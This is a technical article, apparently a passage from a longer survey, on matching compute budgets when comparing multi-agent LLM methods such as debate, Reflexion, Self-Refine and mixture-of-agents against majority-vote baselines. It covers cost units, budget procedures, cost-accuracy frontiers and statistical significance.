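Elapsed time is how long the user waits for an answer. It is easy to measure but hard to reproduce, because it includes delays from slow tools, the network and queues at the provider. Designs that work in parallel do better on this measure. Ten 30-second attempts take about 30 seconds if they run at once and five minutes if they run in sequence, with the same tokens and roughly the same cost.

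Systems can therefore rank differently by time and by tokens. The runs that Patel and colleagues analyzed all used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on five types of task:

| Type of task | Design | Tokens sent | Calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series models | Single agent | 34,800 | 6.1 | 68 |
| Tasks spanning several areas | Multi-agent | 62,900 | 12.5 | 203 |
| Equipment failures | Single agent | 64,900 | 11.8 | 184 |
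| Sensor data | Single agent | 84,500 | 11.7 | 134 |
| Work orders | Single agent | 244,200 | 13.5 | 145 |

The multi-agent runs sent about a quarter as many tokens as the work-order runs but took 40% longer. Patel and colleagues attribute the extra time to coordination between the agents. But single agents took almost as long on the questions about equipment failures, with a similar number of tokens, so coordination probably doesn't explain all of the extra time. The tasks also differed, and some may have required slower tools. Part of the mismatch could come from counting only the tokens sent to the model, since generating a token usually takes longer than reading one. Token counts can therefore be a poor guide to waiting time, but the data don't show whether a multi-agent system would be slower than a single agent on the same task.

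### Two systems in eight units

Suppose two systems built on Claude Opus 5.5 are equally accurate. One takes a majority vote over ten independent attempts, each reading a 2,000-token prompt and writing 1,500 tokens. The other is the 20-turn agent from the earlier example. For elapsed time, assume the model reads instantly and writes 50 tokens per second, the ten attempts run in parallel, and each of the agent's 19 tool calls takes two seconds. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, so the figures for operations and machine time use Wunderlich and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model and hardware, without caching.

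| Unit | Ten attempts | Agent | Attempts that fit the agent's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Completion tokens | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Total tokens | 35,000 | 139,000 | 39 |
| Price without caching | $0.38 | $0.62 | 16 |
| Price with caching | $0.31 | $0.16 | 5 |
| Operations (trillions) | 4,900 | 19,460 | 39 |
| Machine time | 2.9 s | 2.6 s | 8 |
| Elapsed time | 30 s | 118 s | No fixed limit |

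The ten attempts use fewer calls, total tokens and operations, take less elapsed time, and cost less at uncached prices. The agent uses fewer completion tokens and less machine time, and costs less at cached prices.

The last column shows how large a baseline the agent's budget would allow. Matching total tokens would allow a majority vote over 39 attempts, which could be a strong baseline. Matching completion tokens would allow only two attempts, and a vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, is no more accurate on average than a single attempt.

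## Procedures for giving both sides the same budget

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they still have to limit both systems to the same amount. This is easy for a majority vote, which can stop after any number of samples, but the amount many agent systems will use is unknown until they finish. Some researchers set a limit in advance. Others measure what the agent used and give the baseline the same amount. Others don't equalize the budgets and instead compare the systems on both cost and accuracy.

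### A shared cap

The simplest procedure gives every method the same maximum budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) allowed 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output, and chose settings for each method that fit the call limit. Self-consistency drew 20 samples. A debate between six agents over three rounds took 18 calls. Reflexion took at most 19 calls, for ten attempts and nine notes on what had gone wrong.

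They also plotted accuracy against the number of calls and tokens, so readers can compare the methods at any budget below the cap. The first round of a six-agent debate is six independent answers, so debate and self-consistency are the same method for the first six calls, and any effect of debating has to appear after that.

A cap on calls needs no trial runs, but the two sides may still use different amounts. A method that stops early may use far less than its allowance, so comparing final scores favors methods that use all of it. A cap on calls also favors methods with long calls, such as debate. If the cap is on tokens, methods that can stop at any point have an advantage. A majority vote has an answer after any number of samples, while a planner that runs out of tokens halfway through its plan may have none.

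### An equal requested reasoning budget

Tran and Kiela requested the same number of reasoning tokens, B, for both sides. The single model gets all of B in one call. In the sequential system, which has k steps, the agent for each step gets B/k. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and four steps, for example, each agent gets 250. Their other multi-agent designs also divide the budget evenly among the workers. The planner and the agent that combines the results use additional tokens, though Tran and Kiela tried to keep their effect on the budget small.

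The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens that the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B used on the questions that link four facts:

| System | 100 requested | 1,000 requested | 10,000 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 100 | 916 | 1,462 |
| Sequential | 100 | 907 | 1,811 |
| Debate | 100 | 1,000 | 4,465 |
| Four roles in parallel | 100 | 1,000 | 5,785 |
| Ensemble | 100 | 1,000 | 6,230 |

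The systems used similar amounts when the limit was low enough to constrain them all. At a limit of 10,000, designs with several agents each reasoning through the whole question used several times as much as the single call. A high limit therefore favors designs with many agents, while a low limit puts them at a disadvantage because each agent gets only a fraction of the budget and can't pass any unused part to another agent.

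Systems that make several calls can exceed a very low token limit. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the API reported an average of 84 for the single call, 320 for the sequential system and 403 for the ensemble. Google sets a minimum thinking budget for some models, and that minimum probably applies to each call. The 100-token results for this model therefore don't compare the systems at equal amounts of reasoning.

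Tran and Kiela also tried to make the single model use more of its token budget by adding a prompt that told it to look for ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 10,000 tokens, this raised the reported reasoning from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens. But the added prompt changed the instructions as well as the amount of reasoning, so either could explain a better score.

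### Matching at measured cost

Mirzaei let each method run, measured how many tokens it generated and calculated what repeated sampling would have scored with the same number:

1. The model answers each question 16 times independently.
2. A program draws N of the 16 answers without replacement, takes a majority vote and adds up their lengths. It does this 200 times for each of eight values of N from 1 to 16. The averages form a curve of accuracy against tokens.
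3. The rival method answers the same questions. Its cost, c, is the average number of tokens it generates per question, including any critiques and discarded drafts.
4. The program finds the points on the curve just below and just above c and draws a straight line between them. The baseline is the accuracy on that line at c.

If the two points have costs c₁ and c₂ and accuracies A₁ and A₂, the baseline is

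$$A(c)=A_1+\frac{c-c_1}{c_2-c_1}\,(A_2-A_1)$$

Sharing one pool of answers across all values of N takes 16 answers per question, while sampling separately for each value would take 52. But the larger votes drawn from a shared pool overlap heavily. There is only one way to choose 16 answers from 16, so the last point on the curve comes from a single vote on each question.

On GSM8K with the 1.5B model, Self-Refine scored 72.0% and generated 1,784 tokens per question. A single sample averaged 297 tokens, so the same token budget allows six samples. The sampling curve gives 78.3% at that budget, 6.3 points more than Self-Refine. Matching the number of calls instead of tokens would have allowed seven samples.

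Debate generated 2,539 tokens, about as many as 8.6 samples. Mirzaei calculated accuracy at 8 and 12 samples but not in between, so the baseline is 79.2%, the accuracy with 8 samples plus about 14% of the gain from 8 to 12.

Some details of the procedure favor the method being compared with the baseline. Drawing a straight line between two points slightly understates the baseline where its curve is flattening out. Leaving out input tokens also helps some methods. The final call in best-of-N takes eight complete solutions as input, and when Mirzaei reconstructed and counted the method's input tokens, the gap on the same model and benchmark widened from 7.7 to 9.1 points. Methods that use more compute on hard questions also benefit, because the baseline draws about the same number of samples for every question. A baseline that stopped sampling once the first few answers agreed might do better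 with the same average compute.

Matching budgets by measured token use suits methods that determine when to stop, but such a method may stop before reaching the step that distinguishes it from sampling one answer. On the 1.5B model, Reflexion marked its first answer as correct on every question, so it never reflected. It used 323 tokens, about as many as one sample, and its score therefore doesn't show whether reflection helps. Mirzaei recommends reporting how often such a method does more than answer once.

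### One ledger for each episode

An agent that talks to a customer may make dozens of calls before the conversation ends. Yang and Shi set a limit for the whole conversation, or episode, and charged the calls of all the agents to one account:

1. A single agent attempts each of 50 tasks three times without a limit.
2. The experimenters find the 75th percentile of its completion tokens per episode. The multi-agent system's ceiling is four times this number.
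3. The completion tokens of every agent count towards the ceiling, but not those of the model that plays the customer. No single call may use more than a quarter of the ceiling.
4. When little of the budget remains, a notice tells the system to finish with the customer, and it can no longer use tools. When less remains than the single agent's median call used, the program sends a fixed closing message and ends the episode.

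Yang and Shi set the ceiling at four times the 75th percentile of token use, calculated separately for each model and set of tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks, the 75th percentile was 6,672 tokens, so the ceiling was 26,688. They chose a multiple of four because none of the single agent's calibration runs exceeded it, with the longest using 3.85 times the 75th percentile.

A shared budget gives a multi-agent system more room than fixed shares, because any agent can use what the others leave. The ceiling was also five to six times what the single agent used in its median episode, but the single agent had no ceiling and received no notice to finish. To measure the effect of having no ceiling, Yang and Shi capped the single agent at the 75th percentile of its own usage on two sets of tasks, and its scores fell by 4.0 and 6.7 points. These figures probably overstate its advantage in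 the main experiment, where the multi-agent system's ceiling was four times higher.

The budget also depends on how much the single agent writes. GPT-5 nano wrote so much on telecom tasks that the budget was 300,128 tokens, 11 times the budget for Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks. If a single agent gave up early on most tasks, the multi-agent system would get a small budget for reasons unrelated to its design. Yang and Shi therefore also ran the multi-agent system without a token limit in three cases to see whether the limit was causing its low scores.

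### The cost-accuracy frontier

Kapoor and colleagues plotted each system's average accuracy against its average cost in dollars instead of equalizing budgets. The best systems form a frontier, which excludes any system that costs more and is less accurate than another system or a mixture of two others.

A mixture works by sending each problem to system A with probability q and otherwise to system B. Its expected cost and accuracy are

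$$C=q\,C_A+(1-q)\,C_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad R=q\,R_A+(1-q)\,R_B$$

As q increases from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two systems, so a developer can reach any point on that line. The frontier is therefore convex, meaning it never falls below a line between two of its points.

In the HumanEval experiment, calling GPT-4 once per problem scored 89.6% and cost $1.93. No other system was both cheaper and more accurate, but sending 76% of the problems to the warming baseline and 24% to the escalation baseline would also have cost $1.93, with an expected accuracy of 91.2%. GPT-4 alone is therefore not on the frontier.

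The same reasoning applies to the straight lines in Mirzaei's procedure. The baseline for debate is the accuracy of a system that takes 12 samples on 14% of questions and 8 on the rest. The reasoning also shows that the baseline can be too weak for a method with a budget of about two samples. A vote between two samples is no more accurate than one sample, so the curve is flat from one to two. Taking one or three samples with equal probability uses two on average, and it is more accurate whenever a vote among three helps.

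The frontier suits buyers who care about average results over many problems. Mixing systems is less useful for a single important problem, because only one of them will handle it. The frontier depends on which systems the researcher includes. Without the escalation baseline, LDB with GPT-3.5 would have been on it. A system can also reach the frontier through a few lucky runs, so Kapoor and colleagues required a significant difference on both measures before ruling a system out.

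The choice of cost measure can also move systems on or off the frontier. Mistral advertised a model with a chart that used active parameters (those the model uses for each token) as a stand-in for cost. On that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 2 13B cost about the same, but in June 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

### Cost per correct answer

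Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined cost and accuracy into one number. If an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, it takes an average of 1/R independent attempts to get a correct answer. The expected cost is

$$v=\frac{C}{R}$$

A system that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per correct answer. One that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.33.

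Erol and colleagues ran each model eight times on every problem, calculated v for each problem and averaged the results. This differs from dividing the total cost by the number of correct answers. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and a model succeeds every time on one problem and a tenth of the time on another. Its costs per correct answer are $1 and $10, which average $5.50, but dividing the total cost by the number of correct answers gives $1.82. If a model never solves a problem, v is infinite, so the researchers used the estimated price of a human expert whenever that was lower than v.

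Like pass@k, the formula assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer for free, which can make a useless system look cheap. Random guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, so its cost per correct answer is 4C. When Erol and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B guess on GPQA-Diamond, the cost was $0.00021, compared with $8.07 for the best real model, OpenAI's o1. Most of the $8.07 came from questions o1 never solved, for which the calculation adds an expert's fee of $58.

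Including the cost of checking answers changes the result. On the benchmark, o1 averages a 74% success rate at $0.25 per attempt. For a question with the same success rate and cost, if each check costs $1, a correct answer costs an average of $1.69 with o1 and $4.00 with guessing.

Erol and colleagues suggest excluding guessers, requiring the same answer each time the options are shuffled, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failures. Requiring several successes in a row would not be enough here. If three were required, only one set of guesses in 64 would succeed, but guessing would still cost about one cent per success, compared with $1.85 for o1.

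The measure also makes majority voting look worthless. Erol and colleagues found that voting over three or four answers brought no savings on any of six benchmarks, but the formula almost guarantees this result. A vote over three answers triples the cost but multiplies the chance of success on a question by at most 1.25, even if the wrong answers never agree. If checking is free, it is cheaper to keep trying until an answer is correct. The finding is therefore weak evidence against voting where nobody can check the answers. Erol and colleagues also point out that voting can look good if the measure counts waiting time instead.

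An average can also hide large differences between runs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a run takes ten attempts on average, but 12% of runs take more than 20.

### Coordination, exhausted budgets and tuning

A multi-agent system uses part of its budget on plans, messages and summaries. Mirzaei counted all of this text, as did Yang and Shi, while Tran and Kiela left some of it out. Leaving it out can make a large difference. In Yang and Shi's system, every turn with a tool call takes at least two model calls, compared with one for the single agent. A comparison that leaves out this work tests whether dividing a task would help if coordination took no compute, so it omits compute that anyone using the system would need.

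Researchers also need a rule for runs that exceed the budget. Yang and Shi scored these runs as they stood, because an agent may already have completed the task, and recorded separately that the budget had run out. About a third of the multi-agent episodes in their main analysis ran out of budget, so the rule could affect the result considerably.

Dropping unfinished runs can be very misleading, as Mirzaei found by accident. The server's limit was at first too low for prompts containing eight long solutions, so 151 best-of-N requests failed. The remaining questions were easier. On MATH-500, a single chain of reasoning from the 1.5B model scored 67.9% on the 78 remaining questions and 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei raised the limit and ran the missing questions.

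A token limit on each call can favor repeated sampling. Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens cut off some long solutions before the final answer. Methods with a single final answer lost 10% or more of their answers in some cases, while voting lost less than 1% because only some of its samples need to finish. With the 7B model on MATH-500, best-of-N was 2.4 points below the baseline on all 150 questions, but 2.7 points above it on the 109 that every method had answered. Those 109 were probably easier than average, so neither figure is clearly right.

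None of these procedures, as the researchers applied them, charges for the work of tuning a system. If tuning costs F and lowers the cost of each task from v₀ to v₁, it pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{F}{v_0-v_1}$$

tasks. For Kapoor and colleagues' HotPotQA agents, this was 1,350. After 13,500 tasks, the cost of tuning would equal only a tenth of the savings. But the test set had just 200 questions, and on those alone the search cost almost seven times what it saved.

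Counting all of the tuning toward the budget of a small test would make almost any tuned system look inefficient, so in research it is more reasonable to give both sides the same tuning budget. The HotPotQA search used 100 training questions to choose temperatures, worked examples and formatting instructions. A single-model baseline could use the same questions and try the same number of settings.

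### How certain a matched comparison is

Self-Refine scored 6.3 points below its baseline, but on only 150 questions. To estimate how much of such a gap could be due to chance, Mirzaei compared the two methods question by question. Some questions are hard for both, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of this shared variation. Mirzaei estimates that an unpaired comparison would give intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

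The intervals come from the bootstrap. A program draws 150 questions at random from the original 150, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the average difference for this new set and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Self-Refine, the interval ran from −11.5 to −1.2 points.

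That interval excludes zero, but Self-Refine was one of seven methods in the comparison. Even if none of the seven differed from the baseline, seven independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. Mirzaei used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the second smallest by six and so on. Self-Refine's p-value was the second smallest, and the correction raised it from about 0.016 to 0.097, so the gap was no longer significant.

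The number of significant results also depends on which tests the researcher corrects together for multiple comparisons. Of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons across all models and benchmarks, ten were significant after correcting within each combination of model and benchmark, but only two after correcting across all 36.

The standard error of the differences, which measures their typical random error, was usually about 2.6 points. A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so Mirzaei concluded that the experiment could detect differences of about five to six points. However, a true difference of five points would be significant only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured difference smaller as larger. A true difference would have to be about seven points to have an 80% chance of being detected, or more after the Holm correction. Halving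 these detectable differences would take about 600 questions.

A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark and reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that the intervals would have extended about 3 to 8 points on each side.

Results also vary when the same system attempts the same question again. With n questions and m runs of each, the variance of the average difference is

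$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nm}$$

where σ_q² is the variance between questions and σ_r² the variance between runs of the same question. Mirzaei ran each method once and describes the intervals as covering only the variance between questions. This is probably too cautious. If the runs are independent, luck on individual questions also makes the results more spread out, and the bootstrap picks this up. A single run cannot separate the two sources, though, and it misses anything that affects all the questions together, such as a change to the provider's model.

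More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. Yang and Shi's 150 episodes per system came from three runs of 50 tasks, which is less informative than one run of 150 tasks. They accounted for this by resampling tasks with each task's three runs kept together. Their intervals for the difference between systems extended 7 to 12 points on each side. Treating the episodes as 150 separate tasks would probably have made the intervals too narrow. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, though, so repeating them was the only way to get more data from it.

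## Repeated sampling against reflection, debate and mixtures of agents

Many benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer without tools, such as mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. For these questions, a majority vote over independent attempts is the usual baseline for more elaborate methods.

### The 2024 comparison

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared seven strategies under their cap of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Four were self-consistency, debate, Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts, in which the model searches through partial solutions and rates them to decide which to continue. The other three change the prompt. Plan-and-Solve has the model make a plan first, Least-to-Most has it break the question into smaller ones, and Progressive-Hint gives it its earlier answers as hints. The experiments used mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 100 questions from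 each of five datasets covering mathematics, common sense and questions that require combining information from several documents.

Self-consistency usually performed best. The exception among the five datasets was HotpotQA, where it roughly tied with debate and Reflexion and lost to a majority vote over several Plan-and-Solve answers, which is also repeated sampling but with a different prompt.

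On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, Tree of Thoughts did much better than self-consistency with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5. Replacing its ratings of candidate steps with random choices cut accuracy steeply. With GPT-4 proposing steps and GPT-3.5 rating them, it solved 72% of 100 puzzles for $34, compared with 76% for $160 when GPT-4 did both. With GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 rating, it solved only 38%. Self-consistency, which takes a vote among sampled answers, was a weak baseline for this puzzle, because a system could instead have sampled until simple arithmetic confirmed that an answer equaled 24.

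Wang and colleagues suggest why the other methods did worse. In debate, the agents' answers became less varied with each round, which made it harder to correct a shared mistake. Reflexion depends on the model detecting its own errors, but GPT-4 rejected only 16% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and 3% on HotpotQA, while accepting 99% of its correct answers on GSM8K. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when the experimenters told it which answers were correct, information that self-consistency did not have.

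Wang and colleagues reported no confidence intervals, so chance could explain some of the gaps.

### A replication with small models

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The baseline for each method was a majority vote that generated the same number of tokens. The table shows each method's lead over that vote in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that were significant after correction within each combination of model and benchmark.

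| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
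| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-eight, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

None of the 36 comparisons shows a reliable gain. Ten show a reliable loss, and in all ten the model judged or rewrote its own answers. After correction for multiple comparisons across the whole table, only two losses remain significant: best-of-eight with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500.

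Mirzaei decided in advance to group Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and debate, which all make repeated passes over earlier answers. They scored below the vote in all 16 of their comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because methods tested on the same model and benchmark share questions and a baseline, so Mirzaei's more cautious test counts each of the six columns once. It gives a p-value of 0.016.

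Self-Refine generated about five to six times as many tokens as a single chain of thought but was no more accurate. Its accuracy was the same in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth, so its revisions corrected no more answers than they made wrong.

Debate beat a single chain of thought by 2.0 to 3.4 points in all four settings where Mirzaei ran it, but it generated eight to nine times as many tokens. Voting gained more from the same number of tokens. Without this matched baseline, debate would have looked useful. None of debate's four losses to voting was significant on its own, so the evidence against debate is weaker than the evidence against Self-Refine.

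Reflexion's positive scores on the 1.5B model come from the runs in which the model never retried, an extreme case of the failure to notice errors that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-4. The 3B model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions. Mirzaei therefore added a version that always makes three retries, but it was not more accurate than a single chain of thought in any setting. Because this version is Mirzaei's own, its losses are evidence against reflecting without feedback rather than against Reflexion as its developers designed it.

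The difference in temperature is unlikely to explain the losses. Self-Refine and Reflexion ran at temperature 0 and the vote at 0.7, but a single chain of thought was about as accurate at 0 as at 0.7, and in one setting it was more accurate at 0.

The models are small and date from 2024, and both benchmarks test mathematics. Self-Refine's developers proposed it largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a text in many small ways. Mirzaei's results don't show whether it helps there.

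### A result in favor of multi-agent designs

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. They measured cost as estimated machine time and tried many configurations of each method, up to about 20 times the cost of a single answer. These are the best of each:

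| Method | Best configuration | Responses generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | – | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, so it used fewer than the budget allowed. Mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest configuration in the table, but a much smaller one also did well, scoring 70.1% with three proposers and one aggregator (four calls in total). Wunderlich and colleagues recommend using one more proposer than layers, or self-consistency instead when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer. Self-refinement was less accurate than a single chain of thought, in line with Mirzaei's results.

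A mixture's accuracy depended mostly on its proposers. Replacing the 70B Llama aggregator with the 8B version lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while replacing the proposers and keeping the 70B aggregator lowered it to 52.9%.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. If the scores were independent, the interval for mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over self-consistency would be about −1.3 to 6.7 points. Pairing the results by question would narrow this to about −0.1 to 5.5 if it helped as much as Mirzaei estimates. Debate's 1.3-point lead could easily be due to chance, with or without pairing.

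Reporting the best configuration also inflates the scores, because the top scorer tends to have benefited from chance. This probably helped the multi-agent designs more, since they have two settings to vary and self-consistency has only one. However, Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns in neighboring configurations, on a second benchmark (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and with the 8B model. Together, these results are good evidence that mixture-of-agents can at least match voting, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

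### Gains by difficulty

Wunderlich and colleagues also had the 70B model answer every question 20 times. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were correct, hard if fewer than 25% were, and medium otherwise.

| Difficulty | One chain of thought | 1 to 5 times the cost | 15 to 20 times the cost | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 2.2 |
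| Medium | 53.0% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 8.5 |
| Hard | 8.4% | 13.6% | 17.4% | 9.0 |

More than half of each gain came with the first increase in budget. The methods gained the most points on hard questions, but the extra computation removed only 10% of the errors on them, compared with 18% on medium questions and 39% on easy ones. Even at the highest budgets, the methods failed on more than 80% of hard questions.

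The figures support using a larger inference budget on difficult questions. But they average over all the methods, including self-consistency and self-refinement, so they don't show that multi-agent designs have a particular advantage on those questions.

### What reading costs in a debate

A debating agent has to read its peers' answers, which leaves less room for its own reasoning if both must fit within a fixed number of tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) use this tradeoff to derive a formula for the best number of agents in *Think More or Read More?*

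Suppose each agent has a window of W tokens. The window must hold the question (q tokens), some fixed overhead (c), one message of m tokens from each of the other n − 1 agents, and the agent's own reasoning. The room left for reasoning is

$$g(n)=W-q-c-(n-1)\,m$$

An agent with very little room can't finish a solution, while one with plenty gains nothing from more. Nguyen and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of a single agent at different limits:

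$$\beta(n)=p_{\max}\,\frac{g(n)^{\kappa}}{g(n)^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

Here p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which the agent reaches half that accuracy, and κ controls how steep the curve is.

The agents then vote. The vote favors the correct answer if agents choose it more often than the most common wrong answer. If a share w of all wrong answers fall on that one, the margin is

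$$\delta(n)=\beta(n)-w\,[1-\beta(n)]$$

More votes make a positive margin more reliable, but less so if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have correlation ρ, then n agents are worth only n/[1 + ρ(n − 1)] independent votes, which can never exceed 1/ρ. The best group size is the one that maximizes

$$S(n)=\delta(n)\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the measured values are roughly p_max = 0.874, g₀ = 256, κ = 6.9, ρ = 0.35 and w = 0.4, with q = 128, c = 64 and m = 320. A window of 2,000 tokens gives:

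| Agents | Room for reasoning (tokens) | Accuracy of one agent | Margin δ | Equivalent independent votes | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,488 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 0.82 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 0.82 | 2.08 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | −0.16 | 2.18 | −0.24 |

The best size is five agents. A sixth would leave each agent 208 tokens, and the model's median solution takes 264, so most would run out before reaching an answer. With the other values unchanged, the best size is two agents for a window of 1,200 tokens and six for 2,500.

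The formula needs only measurements of agents working alone, so a developer can choose the group size without running any debates. Across five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and four benchmarks, groups of the size given by the formula were on average 1.4 points less accurate than groups of the best size in hindsight.

### Debate against voting in the same window

Agents that vote without communicating keep the whole window for reasoning. In the theory, debate can therefore win only if reading the other answers raises an agent's maximum accuracy by enough to pay for the lost room. Write φ(g) for β/p_max, the share of its maximum accuracy that an agent reaches with g tokens, and Δ for the increase in that maximum. The condition is

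$$\Delta\,\varphi(g(n)) > p_{\max}\,[\varphi(g(1))-\varphi(g(n))]$$

In the example, reading has to raise the maximum by only 0.6 points for a group of five to benefit. A group of six would need an increase of more than 100 points, which is impossible.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the sign of Δ, measured with ample room, depended on the model. Reading one peer's answer raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.0 and 3.8 points, respectively.

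They then compared debate with voting in 980 settings, covering every combination of the five models, four benchmarks, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and seven group sizes from two to eight. Voting was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of the settings. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, and the difference was not significant in the rest.

A developer could avoid many of these losses, which come from groups too large for their windows. Averaged over all 980 points, voting scored 69.3% and debate 55.0%. When both used the best group size for debate in each window, voting averaged 69.4% and debate 67.8%. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with windows of 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, voting and debate were indistinguishable.

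The experiment matches the window and the number of agents, but not the total number of tokens. Each debater answered twice and each voter once, so debate made twice as many calls, and it still did worse than voting. But the theory puts debate at an avoidable disadvantage by limiting the first round to g(n) tokens, even though the agents have nothing to read yet. If the agents could use the full window in that round, they would start from the same answers as the voters.

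### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues, Mirzaei, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test mixture-of-agents, so they disagree with Wunderlich and colleagues only about debate, which beat voting by 1.3 points.

Theory also gives a reason to expect debate and voting to perform similarly. Mirzaei cites a proof by Choi and colleagues that, in a simple model of debate, the agents' belief in the correct answer does not change on average from round to round. Reading the other agents' answers can persuade an agent to drop a wrong answer or a right one, and the two effects cancel. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports this kind of pattern in open models, where debate's many wins and losses against voting largely canceled out, leaving debate only slightly ahead on average.

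In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate lowered Ministral-3-8B's score on GSM-Hard, a harder variant of GSM8K, from 24.7% with a single answer to 20.7%, while using more than twice as many tokens. When the model corrected its own answers without seeing any others, its score rose to 48.3%, a far better result for self-correction than Mirzaei's.

**Answer format.** On a multiple-choice benchmark like MMLU-Pro, wrong answers can pile up on one tempting option, which weakens voting. For four of Nguyen and colleagues' five models, wrong answers were more concentrated on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. But voting still beat debate on MMLU-Pro in their experiments, by 0.2 to 6.6 points at debate's best group sizes, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The studies also extracted answers differently. Wunderlich and colleagues took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability,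 so every run produced an answer. In Mirzaei's experiment, the token limit cut off some answers, which may have hurt Self-Refine but hardly affected debate.

Model size alone doesn't explain why some results were positive and others negative. A 70B model may be better at combining answers than a 7B model, but some mixtures were also on the cost-accuracy frontier when Wunderlich and colleagues used the 8B model, and debate did worse than voting in Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.

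Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, so the text that agents read during debate didn't add to the measured cost. Wunderlich and colleagues counted reading too and still found debate ahead. Counting reading in Mirzaei's experiment would make debate look worse and widen the disagreement. The unit of cost matters more for Nguyen and colleagues' results, because reading leaves less room for reasoning in their experiments. They note that this effect disappears if each agent has a separate allowance for reasoning, as in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments.

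**Tuning.** Wunderlich and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at four agents and that more than two rounds seldom helped. Wang and colleagues used six agents and three rounds, and Mirzaei used three agents that each answered three times. If the last round of Mirzaei's debates added nothing, dropping it would cut their compute by about a third. Based on Mirzaei's sampling curves, this would narrow debate's gap to repeated sampling by 0.6 to 2.3 points, but debate would still be behind in all four settings. Wunderlich and colleagues' prompt told agents to treat the other solutions as advice, while the prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) tells them to verify the other answers before giving a new one. Mirzaei tried only one prompt wording for each method.

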